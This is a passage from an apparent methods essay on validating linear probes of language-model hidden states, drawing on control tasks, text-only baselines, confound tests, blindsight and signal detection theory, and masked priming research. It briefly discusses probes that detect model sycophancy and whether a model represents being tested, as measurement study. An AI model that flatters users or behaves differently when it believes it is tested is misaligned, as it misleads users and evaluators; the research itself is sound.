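The easiest control is to test the probe on examples of a different kind from those it was trained on. A probe can't learn the locations of landmarks that are missing from its training labels. If it places those landmarks correctly, the information probably came from the model, unless their names reveal the city, as "Brooklyn Bridge" does.

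Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, applied this control to grammar in 25 models. Their very simple probe used the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as its weights. They fitted probes on one grammatical phenomenon, tested them on other phenomena, and compared them with probes fitted on shuffled labels.

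They also tested the probes at words before the grammatical error, where the probes should fail. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until "likes", so a probe for grammaticality should find no difference at "dogs". At such positions, the probes' accuracy stayed within 3% of the accuracy of the shuffled-label probes. At the end of the sentence, the grammar probes generalized to a broad range of phenomena and, to some extent, to other languages.

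Testing a probe on new topics does not rule out a cue in the text that all the topics share. If the false statements in every topic tend to mention rarer names, a probe that detects rare names will pass the test.

### Random labels and untrained networks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always get tag 17. ELMo's training couldn't have prepared it for these random assignments, so the probe had to memorise the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

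| Hidden states | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small network, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small network, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real tags and memorised less, though it still got 71.2% of the random tags right, which takes a lot of memorising.

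The last row shows a different control, in which Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word embeddings through a network with random weights. A linear probe on the result reached 96.3%, only 0.3 points below layer 2. By accuracy alone, ELMo's training seemed to have added almost nothing to that layer. The selectivity figures suggest that probes on the untrained network depended more on recognising individual words. Training made a clearer difference on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. Probes reached 79.9% on the untrained network, 84.5% on layer 2 and 89.7% on layer 1.

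If a probe is more accurate on a trained network than on an untrained one, it is detecting something that training produced, though this may not be the property the probe is meant to detect.

Pimentel and colleagues objected to selectivity because memorising words is part of knowing a language, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. The score on random tags also depends on the hidden states, because the tags are easier to learn when the hidden states clearly distinguish one word from another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe based on prompting that learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, making it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect a probe, but it doesn't prove that the information is missing from the model.

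Random word tags are also the wrong control for most current probes, which give one answer for a whole text. Researchers instead have to randomise whatever the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict which states would restore a correct answer when transplanted. States from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

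### A classifier that gets only the text

A probe can pass all of these tests and still find only what is obvious from the wording. To check for this, researchers train a second classifier on the text itself, usually a linear one that uses word counts and gives less weight to words that appear in most texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to beat both a text classifier and a constant guess of the most common label before treating it as evidence of information inside the model.

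Many probes perform only slightly better than a classifier that sees just the text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests probes that detect when a model is telling users what they want to hear. Classifiers using only word counts reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97, which were at most 0.08 below those of the probes and in one case 0.01 below. Surface features can also match a probe when models write their answers freely.

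A word-count classifier can't tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", so a probe may outperform it just by using word order. The comparison also depends on which text the classifier gets. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for whether a model will decide to step in were only modestly better than a text classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. The later comparison is fair only if the classifier also gets the written reasoning, which may state the decision outright.

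Subtracting one score from the other can also mislead, because the probe and the text classifier may be right about different cases. Suppose "love" is usually a noun in some collection of texts, and a hidden state identifies only the cases where it is a verb. A probe on that state would do worse than a table listing each word's usual part of speech, even though the state contains information the table lacks. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives one probe both the baseline and the hidden state, gives another only the baseline, and subtracts the second score from the first. In ELMo, with word embeddings as the baseline, simple subtraction suggested that usable information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits to 0.16 between the first layer and the second. With the conditional method it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent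 loss was information that the word embeddings already supplied.

Another way is to look only at the cases where the probe and a simple text baseline disagree. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) compares a classifier on Qwen3.8 27B with a table that gives each word its most common emphasis label. Where they differed, the classifier was right for 51.4% of the words and the table for 30.8%, so the model had evidently used the context.

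In *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a baseline without hidden states beat the probe. The study tested whether a model about to choose one path also represents the path it will reject. Each prompt described a small map of invented places with rewards at the ends, and Gemma-4-31B had to answer A or B. The probe had to identify, from the hidden state just before the answer, which of six candidates was the place two steps along the rejected path. It had to be right on both of two related maps, which guessing would achieve about 2.8% of the time.

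On 293 pairs of maps, the probe scored 0.020. The baseline scored 0.195 using seven simple features of the text and the model's choice of A or B. The baseline shows how well someone could score without looking inside the model, though it was not strictly text-only because it included the model's choice.

The probe couldn't identify even places written in the prompt, so its low score doesn't show that the model ignored the other path. A better probe scored about 0.69 in exploratory tests, but elimination could explain this. Only two places lay two steps from the start, one on each path, and a control that found the one on the chosen path and then named the other scored 0.818. Sion redesigned the maps so that the rejected path had two branches. Swapping the branches' roles changed the right answer but not the choice or the list of places. In the version that made it hardest to work out the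 answer from the list of candidates, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, no better than chance. The same setup identified the first place on the chosen path 88.6% of the time, so this failure is more informative than the earlier one.

### Changes that should not move the probe

Even a probe that clearly beats the text classifier may be measuring a mixture of the intended property and something else. Suppose a score for restaurant reviews adds 1 point for good service and half a point for good food. Reviews that praise the service get 1 or 1.5, and reviews that criticise it get 0 or 0.5. The score separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but it also changes when only the food does. Researchers call an unwanted influence like the food a nuisance.

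Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how common this is in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One set of probes was trained to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. Klein then had a language model change only the names, pronouns and other gendered words in new biographies. The best Qwen probe had an AUC of 0.998. Among the Qwen probes that were statistically as accurate, changing the gendered words moved the average score by 9% to 42% of the distance from surgeon to nurse. Replacing neutral words with synonyms hardly moved the scores. In restaurant reviews, rewriting the comments about food moved the Qwen service scores by 54% to 83% of the corresponding distance.

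The cause was mostly the probes' training data. In ordinary product reviews, words like "I" and "my" are about as common in praise as in complaints. When Klein selected training reviews so that these words appeared mainly with one opinion, the probes learned to rely on them. With balanced training data, the systematic shifts mostly disappeared, though some remained for restaurants. Choosing probes by how well they did on male nurses and female surgeons also helped. For Qwen, this reduced the average shift from 22% to 13% with almost no loss of accuracy.

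These checks cover only the confounds that somebody has thought of, and claims about knowledge can have many. For example, the right answers to the Volvo B58 question repeat a word from the question. A probe that favoured answers with repeated words would have ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" near the top without any information about who makes the bus. Gekhman's probe may not have worked this way, but a single example can't rule it out. Testing the probe on questions where the repeated word points to a wrong answer could rule it out.

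### When the direction depends on the prompt

Some probes are not trained on examples like the ones they later score. Researchers write one set of prompts with the property they want to detect and one set without it, then use the difference between the average hidden states as the probe's weights. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes of this kind that are supposed to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. He wrote six ways of announcing a test and six of suggesting ordinary use, and put all 36 combinations around identical tasks.

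Two directions built from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With different wordings, the cosine was 0.37. When Noël changed only the description of ordinary use, the correlation between probe score and model size across four Qwen2.5 models ranged from +0.94 to −0.82. Two published studies had disagreed about whether such scores rise or fall with model size, and both results fell within the range his prompts produced. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores.

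The test set was also flawed, because word counts alone separated its two classes with an AUC of 0.993. Noël also randomised the labels used to define an existing probe direction. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the usual procedure keeps the best layer, so a meaningless direction has many chances to score well.

These results show that one prompt is too few to compare models, and that adding more test questions doesn't fix this. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine wordings, even if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. The results don't show that models fail to represent being tested. Researchers build probes for truth in the same way, so those probes need the same check.

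### Letter fragments and grammatical rules

Psychologists argued over a similar problem in experiments on artificial grammars, which Arthur Reber began in the late 1960s. People memorise strings of letters such as VTVTM and VTTVTRM, without being told that rules determine which letters can follow which. They then sort new strings into those that obey the rules and those that don't. They do better than chance but can't say much about the rules. In one small experiment quoted in *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, people were right 65% of the time when they said they were guessing. The original explanation was that people had learned the rules unconsciously.

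In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) argued that before concluding that people are unaware of what they have learned, an experimenter has to show that the awareness test covers the information that produces their performance. They called this the information criterion. For example, someone may remember only that the letter fragments VT and TVT came up a lot, and accept new strings that contain them. This person will sort many strings correctly and fail to state the rules, but has no unconscious knowledge of the rules, and might describe the fragments well if asked. According to *Chunking or not chunking*, most later studies support learning from fragments over learning of abstract rules.

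The criterion also applies well to the labels researchers give probes. Suppose a probe labelled "valid argument" responds to how familiar the conclusion sounds. If the model calls an argument with a familiar conclusion invalid and the probe classifies it as valid, the mismatch doesn't reveal knowledge of validity missing from the model's answer. The remedies are similar too. Psychologists can write strings that break the rules but consist of common fragments, just as Klein tested probes on examples of male nurses. A group that sorts the strings without having memorised any serves as a control, as an untrained network does for a probe.

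The parallel with people is weaker here because a probe's accuracy depends partly on the probe's own training. People sort the strings themselves, so even if they use only fragments, they have learned those fragments. With a probe, the shortcut may exist only in weights that the researcher trained. Random labels, untrained networks and text classifiers address this possibility, which Shanks and St. John didn't have to consider. Their criterion also requires the information to be responsible for the subject's behaviour, and establishing that for a model takes an intervention.

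## Blindsight and the difference between missing information and a high threshold

Even when the information a probe finds clearly comes from the model, and the model still answers wrongly, the information may have reached the output but fallen below a threshold. Psychologists have argued for forty years about whether something similar happens in blindsight. A patient who denies seeing a light may have no experience of it, or may have a faint experience that he is unwilling to call seeing.

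### Correct guesses about unseen lights

In 1973 Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost tested patients with brain damage who said they could see nothing in part of their visual field. When a light appeared there, they could still move their eyes towards it, as Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022) recount in *The nature of blindsight*. Researchers already knew that monkeys without a visual cortex could tell some orientations and brightnesses apart, and that one such monkey had recovered a good deal of visually guided behaviour after daily training.

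A year later, Weiskrantz and colleagues tested DB on shape and orientation as well as location. According to Overgaard and Mogensen, he could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one. He scored well above chance, and did better with larger figures.

GY, the most studied blindsight patient, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere in a traffic accident at the age of eight. He said he had lost all the vision to his right, and as a boy he walked into lamp-posts. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), describes an experiment that Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Weiskrantz ran with him in 1997. In each trial, a black disc flashed three times somewhere in GY's blind field during one of two 600-millisecond intervals, and he had to say which interval it was. At some locations he could do this very well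 while reporting no awareness of the disc. When the researchers told him where the disc would appear, he chose the right interval 98% and 97% of the time at two locations, but reported awareness on only 65% and 62% of trials. On about a third of the trials, he was right about a disc that he didn't report being aware of.

Patients rarely use this ability unless somebody tells them to guess. Anthony Marcel wrote in 1986 that even a thirsty patient won't reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Phillips finds the example fanciful, because these patients can't recognise a glass there and most have a healthy half of the visual field to rely on. Some patients do use the ability unprompted. TN, who was blind on both sides, walked down a corridor without help and avoided the obstacles in it. Petra Stoerig found patients who detected stimuli just as well without a cue as with one.

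### How a threshold hides a signal

Signal detection theory explains how someone can guess well about a light and still deny seeing it. It assumes that every trial produces an internal response of some strength, x. When there is no light, x varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, because the visual system is noisy. When there is a light, x varies by the same amount around a higher average, d′. The subject says "seen" if x is above a threshold t. If both sets of responses follow bell curves,

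P("seen" when there is a light) = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

P("seen" when there is none) = 1 − Φ(t)

Suppose d′ is 1.5 and the threshold is 3 standard deviations above the noise average. The subject then says "seen" on 7% of the trials with a light (1 − Φ(1.5)) and on about 0.1% of the trials without one. If half the trials have a light, 53% of the answers are correct, and the subject looks almost completely blind.

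Now give the same subject GY's task. Each trial produces two responses, one per interval, and the subject picks the interval with the stronger one. The difference between the two responses has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent responses add up. The chance of a correct choice is therefore

P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.06) = 0.86

The threshold does not appear in this formula. On about 93% of trials, neither response reaches 3, so the subject would deny seeing a light in either interval. Across all trials, the subject still chooses the correct interval 86% of the time. The same formula converts d′ to AUC, so a two-interval task measures for a person what AUC measures for a probe or a margin.

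The subject could also do much better on the yes-no task without any change in eyesight. With a threshold of 0.75, midway between the two averages, the subject would answer correctly 77% of the time.

The argument predates research on blindsight. In 1898 Boris Sidis reported that people could guess what was on cards they said were too far away to see, and concluded that each of us contains a second, "subwaking" self. By 1960 Charles Eriksen and others had a simpler explanation, that the subjects saw the cards faintly. A faint impression is enough to beat chance when someone has to choose, but may be too weak for them to say they saw anything. John Campion, Richard Latto and Y. M. Smith applied the same reasoning to blindsight in 1983. They also suggested that light might have scattered into the healthy part of the visual field, or that some visual cortex might have survived.

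### Does a high threshold explain blindsight?

Phillips has revived and extended their case. He argues that patients with blindsight have conscious vision in the "blind" field, but that it is so poor and unlike ordinary sight that they set a very high threshold for calling it seeing.

Some of his best evidence comes from changes in the wording of instructions. In 2001, Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed bright spots in GY's blind field and told him to press a button when he saw something. He rarely pressed it, except for spots near the centre of his vision, where some cortex had survived. Told to press it when he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the field. Weiskrantz had reported a similar change in another patient, EY. The light and the damage were the same under both instructions, and a higher threshold for "see" than for "aware" would easily explain the difference.

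Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey also measured GY's threshold. In a yes-no task, it was about 2 standard deviations above the neutral point, which is midway between the averages for noise and signal. In a two-interval task, it was close to neutral. The subject in the worked example has a threshold 2.25 standard deviations above neutral, close to GY's in the yes-no task, so the example is not an exaggeration.

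#### More than two answers

A yes-no question may be too crude. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested GR, a 31-year-old woman who had lost the upper right quarter of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. They showed her a triangle, circle or square in that area 33 times, each time asking which shape it was and whether she had seen it. She reported seeing 7 and named 6 of them correctly. Of the 26 she said she hadn't seen, she named 12 correctly, where guessing would give about 9.

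In the next experiment GR could choose between "not seen", "weak glimpse" (something was there, but she had no idea what), "almost clear image" and "clear image". The clearer she rated a shape, the more often she was right about it, in the damaged quarter as well as the healthy one. When the researchers counted only "clear image" as seeing, the results looked almost the same as with the yes-no question. GR had apparently been saying "no" to shapes she saw unclearly.

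The numbers are very small, though. Someone guessing would name at least 12 of 26 shapes correctly about one time in eight, so the first experiment is weak evidence that GR had blindsight. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, add that the 33 presentations were spread over 11 places and 3 durations. Some combinations of place and duration may have made the shapes both clearer to GR and easier to name.

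A larger study tested SL, a woman whose left primary visual cortex had been destroyed by a stroke, and kept the place and duration of the stimuli constant. When SL had to choose between "seen" and "guessed", she said she had guessed on almost every trial about orientation or colour. She was still right on 57% of the guesses about orientation and 60% of those about colour, both better than chance over 320 trials. When she rated her awareness on a graded scale, she did better than chance only on trials where she reported at least some awareness.

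That seems to support Phillips, but Michel and Lau point out in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021) that SL performed at chance in four of the five tasks with the graded scale, and reported some awareness on more than half of the trials. She may have noticed that something had appeared without being aware of its colour or direction, and that kind of experience can't explain a correct answer about colour.

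#### Differences in sensitivity

If a high threshold were the whole explanation, GY would be equally sensitive in both kinds of task once researchers had allowed for the threshold. Azzopardi and Cowey tested this in 1997 with stationary targets. GY was more sensitive when he chose between two intervals than when he answered yes or no, even after the √2 correction, and people with normal sight showed no such difference. Azzopardi and Cowey's *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998) then compared stationary with moving targets. The threshold was enough to explain the gap between GY's two scores for moving targets but not for stationary ones.

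They later suggested that GY's threshold might be unstable. If it shifts from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s, his sensitivity in the yes-no task appears to be

apparent d′ = d′ / √(1 + s²)

With a true d′ of 1.5 and s = 1, the apparent value is 1.06. The two-interval score stays at 86%, because that task doesn't use the threshold. GY's successive answers depended on one another in a way that fits this explanation, which Phillips adopts. Michel and Lau ask why the threshold should be unstable for stationary targets but not for moving ones. They suggest that GY has no conscious experience of the stationary targets to guide him in setting it, in which case the instability results from his lack of awareness.

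Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same gap in two monkeys after removing the primary visual cortex on one side. When a target always appeared in one of two places, the monkeys looked at the right place 94% and 92% of the time. When many trials had no target and the monkeys had to keep their eyes still on those trials, they looked at the targets that did appear only 51% and 58% of the time, though their forced-choice scores predicted 88% and 85%. The gap remained in measures of sensitivity that don't depend on the threshold, and it didn't occur with faint targets in the healthy half of the visual field. The monkeys were, if anything, too ready to respond, so a high threshold can't explain their misses, although an unstable one still might.

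#### Equal performance with unequal awareness

Michel and Lau's main evidence is a 2011 experiment in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli on GY's sighted side until he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side. Michel and Lau conclude that his awareness was impaired relative to his sensitivity, whether or not he had some faint experience. General caution can't explain the difference, because both figures come from the same man in the same experiment, and he was equally willing to bet money on his answers for both sides.

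Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop by its position, and someone who can't perceive shapes can tell by its colour. GY may likewise have relied on different visual information on each side and set a different threshold for each.

He gives a similar answer to an experiment in which Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the place where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. With high-contrast patterns on his blind side, GY wrongly named the pattern's actual location 62% of the time. When they asked him where the pattern was, he named that location 64% of the time, so the change of instruction made almost no difference. Persaud and Cowey thought he could have followed the instruction if the information had been conscious. But GY may have chosen the side with the stronger signal by default and switched to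 the other side only when he saw the pattern. With a very high threshold for seeing, he would hardly ever have switched.

Michel and Lau also suggest that there may be one threshold for having an experience and another for reporting it, and that damage to the visual cortex could raise the first. Their reason for separating the two is that neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when there is no elephant, but this doesn't make people see a faint one. They also cite a study in which researchers altered activity in the visual cortex of mice on unpredictable trials. This shifted the animals' threshold but hardly changed their sensitivity, and the mice couldn't have adjusted their strategy that quickly. Phillips considers one threshold simpler than two, and thinks that changing the wording from "see" to "aware" is more likely to affect reporting than experience. Michel and Lau answer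 that if every threshold effect is only a matter of reporting, no experiment could show impaired awareness with equal sensitivity.

#### Later replies

Brogaard and Gatzia argue in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception* that tests with two alternatives already control for the threshold, so Phillips's worry doesn't apply to them. But those tests only establish that GY's sensitivity is real, which Phillips accepts. The evidence that GY is unaware still comes from his reports, which do depend on a threshold. Brogaard and Gatzia's stronger argument is that the awareness some patients report is indirect and lacks the character of conscious vision, much as Michel and Lau say of SL.

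Derrien and colleagues think both sides' models are too simple. They describe patients who can reliably report that they "felt something" in the blind field but do no better than chance when they have to choose between alternatives. About half of one group of patients showed this pattern, which is almost the opposite of blindsight, but the finding still needs confirmation. Block, who believes in unconscious perception, says in his debate with Phillips that he finds experiments on healthy people more convincing, because brain damage makes patients' responses hard to interpret.

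A high threshold is clearly part of blindsight, and it may fully explain GY's blindsight for moving targets. His results with stationary targets are harder to explain that way. The remaining dispute is about whether a signal below the threshold is a faint experience or no experience at all, which sensitivity measurements can't settle.

### A model that answers YES every time

With a language model, researchers can read the signal and the threshold directly. The signal is the margin, and the threshold is zero when the model has to choose between YES and NO. Villuri and colleagues used this to explain why Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions.

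Their material came from 30 logical structures, each written out on 20 topics. The model received each set of premises once with the valid conclusion and once with an altered one. Most alterations added or removed a negation, but some only moved words around. For example, one swapped "application" and "module" in "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" (CI is an automated testing service).

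The researchers got the probe's AUC of 0.96 by training it on 29 structures at a time and testing it on the remaining one. A probe on hidden states from the conclusion without its premises reached 0.82, so the original probe was partly detecting how plausible a conclusion sounds. But when the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the conclusion-only probe fell to 0.59, while the probe with the premises reached 0.92. The model had therefore computed something about whether the conclusion followed.

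#### One number

The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If margins follow a bell curve, only about two in a million would be negative, so it's no surprise that none of the 1,200 were. Qwen's threshold was far too low for it ever to output NO, which is the opposite of GY's problem, since his threshold was too high for him to say "yes" to a stationary target.

Villuri and colleagues then moved the threshold from 0 to about 2.93. They chose the threshold using 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They got the same result without labels by setting the threshold to the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

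Signal detection theory predicts almost exactly this figure. The margins for valid and invalid conclusions had a d′ of 1.72, so a threshold midway between the two averages should give an accuracy of Φ(0.86), or 80.5%. The correction gave the model no new information about logic.

Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They lowered the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The margin's AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples reordered the conclusions somewhat (the rank correlation between before and after was 0.79), but most of the improvement came from the change in threshold. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90%. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the written reasoning probably added some computation.

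#### Other prompts and larger models

The researchers also varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 versions that used answer words with an ordinary meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about 2 standard deviations from zero, every model was at chance, however well its margin ranked the conclusions. The AUC of the margin varied much less than accuracy did. An evaluation that reports only accuracy can therefore make a model look incompetent because of how the prompt is worded.

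The 0.6B model already had the bias before it was trained to behave as an assistant, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the training didn't cause it. The 4B model was close to neutral at the same stage.

The 8B model made a different kind of error, leaving out both YES and NO in 113 of its 1,200 free-form answers. This lowered its score to 85%, compared with 93% for the 4B model. When the researchers allowed only those two words, it scored 94%. So a model's answer can also fail to show what the model has worked out because it doesn't follow the format.

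### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for an answer that is no better than chance:

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold, or a prompt that does so |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low, and about the same as the margin | Nothing that relies on information already there |

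Miscalibration and concealment can occur together. The 0.6B model was mostly miscalibrated, but the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, so a little of the information was also concealed. The difference shrank to 0.010 for the 4B model and 0.008 for the 8B model. Even a gap this small can matter for particular questions. The probe gave the right answer on 63% of the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong.

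"Absent" is the hardest of the three to establish, because a linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly. Even when the information is absent, the model might still be able to work out the answer. For example, a model that can't follow a long path silently might manage it by writing down its position after each move.

#### The maze

To check that their method wouldn't find hidden information everywhere, the researchers needed a task with no clues in the wording. They described an ant making a series of moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a certain position. Every false position was the true end of some other path of the same length, so the position alone couldn't show whether the answer was yes or no. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

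The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so there was almost no information to detect. For paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.59 and the probe's was 0.70.

The shorter paths are a partial exception to the conclusion that a bad threshold explains most of the gap. The probe's advantage there was 0.118, the largest in the study. The margin was only slightly better than chance, so moving the threshold couldn't have helped much, and most of the little that the model had worked out was concealed. This modest effect suggests that the proportions in the logic task may not hold for other tasks.

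#### When the model writes its own answer

Many claims that models know more than they show come from experiments where the model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues also ran an experiment of this kind, in which models wrote the conclusions themselves. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

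When the researchers labelled answers by matching keywords, the ten features had an AUC of 0.870 on new structures and the hidden states 0.856. Because keyword matching is a poor measure of correctness, they also had two strong language models judge the answers. For the 4B model, under the stricter of two definitions of "correct", the features scored 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818. Combining the two did not improve the score. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which anyone could spot without looking inside the model.

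The hidden states may have contained information about correctness that the text didn't, but this experimental design can't show that, because the visible answer already explains the probe's success. A one-word answer to a fixed question wouldn't explain it, and researchers can compare the probe with the margin by which that word outscored the alternatives.

### Applying the tests to models

When Villuri and colleagues restricted the small model to YES and NO, it still chose YES every time. That restriction forces an answer but leaves the threshold in place, as telling a patient to say "yes" or "no" would. The true equivalent of GY's two-interval task is to run the model separately on a valid conclusion and an invalid one, then check which has the higher margin. The AUC of 0.89 means that the valid conclusion has the higher margin in 89% of such pairs.

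Showing the model both conclusions and asking whether A or B follows would be a different test, since the model may prefer one letter regardless of which conclusion it stands for. Letters can also reverse the model's ranking, which is worse because no change of threshold can correct the answers. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so it still contained the information but ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards.

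A fitted threshold is also specific to its prompt. In the logic task, one threshold worked across all 30 structures but transferred only partly to other wordings. Accuracy was 77% to 83% where the average margins were similar and 63% to 75% where they differed by about 2 standard deviations. If researchers pool answers to several prompts, these differences in average margin act like GY's unstable threshold and make the margin look less sensitive than it is. Researchers should compute the margin's AUC separately for each prompt before concluding that a probe has found information the output lacks.

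Researchers can test how well a score separates two kinds of case, and where the answer switches, in a person, a monkey or a model without assuming anything about consciousness. Azzopardi and Cowey's comparison also applies to models. If a probe is still more sensitive than the margin after researchers have allowed for the threshold, a bad threshold can't fully explain the difference, just as it couldn't for GY's stationary targets.

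One part of the dispute, whether a signal below the threshold is a faint experience, doesn't carry over to language models. A claim that a model has worked out whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on whether the model has any experience. Phillips and his critics can accept the same measurements of GY and still disagree about what he sees. *Who's afraid of response bias?* warns that researchers who remove every threshold effect may also discard evidence about experience, which matters if they want to explain experience.

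## Comparing the probe and the answer on equal terms

To claim that a probe is more sensitive than a model's answer, researchers have to measure both sensitivities on the same scale. Psychologists who studied masked priming often measured only one of the two sensitivities they were comparing, and for decades they drew conclusions that their data didn't support.

In masked priming, a word or picture called the prime appears for a few hundredths of a second between meaningless patterns that make it very hard to see. A clearly visible target follows. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed people number primes for 43 milliseconds each, between strings of random letters, then asked whether a second number was larger or smaller than 5. People answered about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5. Other people did little better than chance when asked whether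 a prime was there, or whether it was a number or random letters.

Dehaene and colleagues concluded that people had unconsciously worked out whether the prime was larger or smaller than 5. In many later studies, researchers found near-chance performance on the direct test and a statistically significant effect on the indirect test, and likewise concluded that people process more than they can report. But the direct test measures how often people are right on a single trial, while a significance test checks only whether the average effect differs from zero. With enough trials, even a tiny effect will be significant.

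### Significant but useless

The problem became clear when Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues published data that others could reanalyse. In 2014 they had reported that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Participants watched videos of suspects and judged who had lied, and they were right 49.6% of the time. They also sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest" after being shown a masked photograph of a suspect, and were slightly faster when the word matched what the suspect had done.

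Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, asked how well reaction times distinguish matching trials from mismatching ones. The average difference was 4.4 milliseconds with a standard error of 2.0, which is statistically significant. But each person's reaction times had a trial-to-trial standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds, so d′ was only 4.4/146.5, or 0.03.

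They then classified each trial as matching if the person responded faster than their own median, and as mismatching otherwise. This was right 50.6% of the time. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the best threshold for each person, accuracy stayed just below 54%, which is about what people achieve when they judge lies in the ordinary way. The reaction times contained no more information about who was lying than the participants' guesses did.

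This median split is in effect a probe with a single number as its input. It puts the indirect test on the same scale as the direct one, so researchers can subtract one d′ from the other. When the indirect d′ is reliably higher, psychologists call the difference an indirect task advantage.

Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, illustrate the error with the weights of newborn babies. Boys weigh about 100 grams more than girls on average, but weights within each sex have a standard deviation of about 400 grams. Someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight therefore has a d′ of 0.25 and is right about 55% of the time. If they compare the average weights of 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls, the difference is almost ten standard errors. The usual argument would treat the comparison of averages as a sensitive indirect test and the guessing as a poor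 direct one, although both use the same weights.

They also repeated the reaction-time part of Dehaene's experiment with 24 people and 256 trials per test. People were again faster when prime and target matched, by 12 milliseconds. The direct test, in which people now judged whether the prime was larger or smaller than 5, gave a d′ of 0.26, and the indirect test gave 0.25. With this many trials, the direct result was clearly above chance. When the researchers kept only seven people and 112 trials each, as in one of the original direct tests, the direct result was no longer significant. Dehaene's participants may have looked unaware of the primes partly because the direct test had too few people and trials.

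Meyen and colleagues then reanalysed 15 influential studies, whose authors had claimed an indirect advantage in 44 comparisons. They found an indirect advantage in 8 of the 44. Another 35 were inconclusive, and in the remaining comparison the direct test was significantly better. Where they had to make assumptions, they chose ones that favoured an indirect advantage. An inconclusive comparison doesn't support a claim that the two tests differ in sensitivity, though a difference is still possible.

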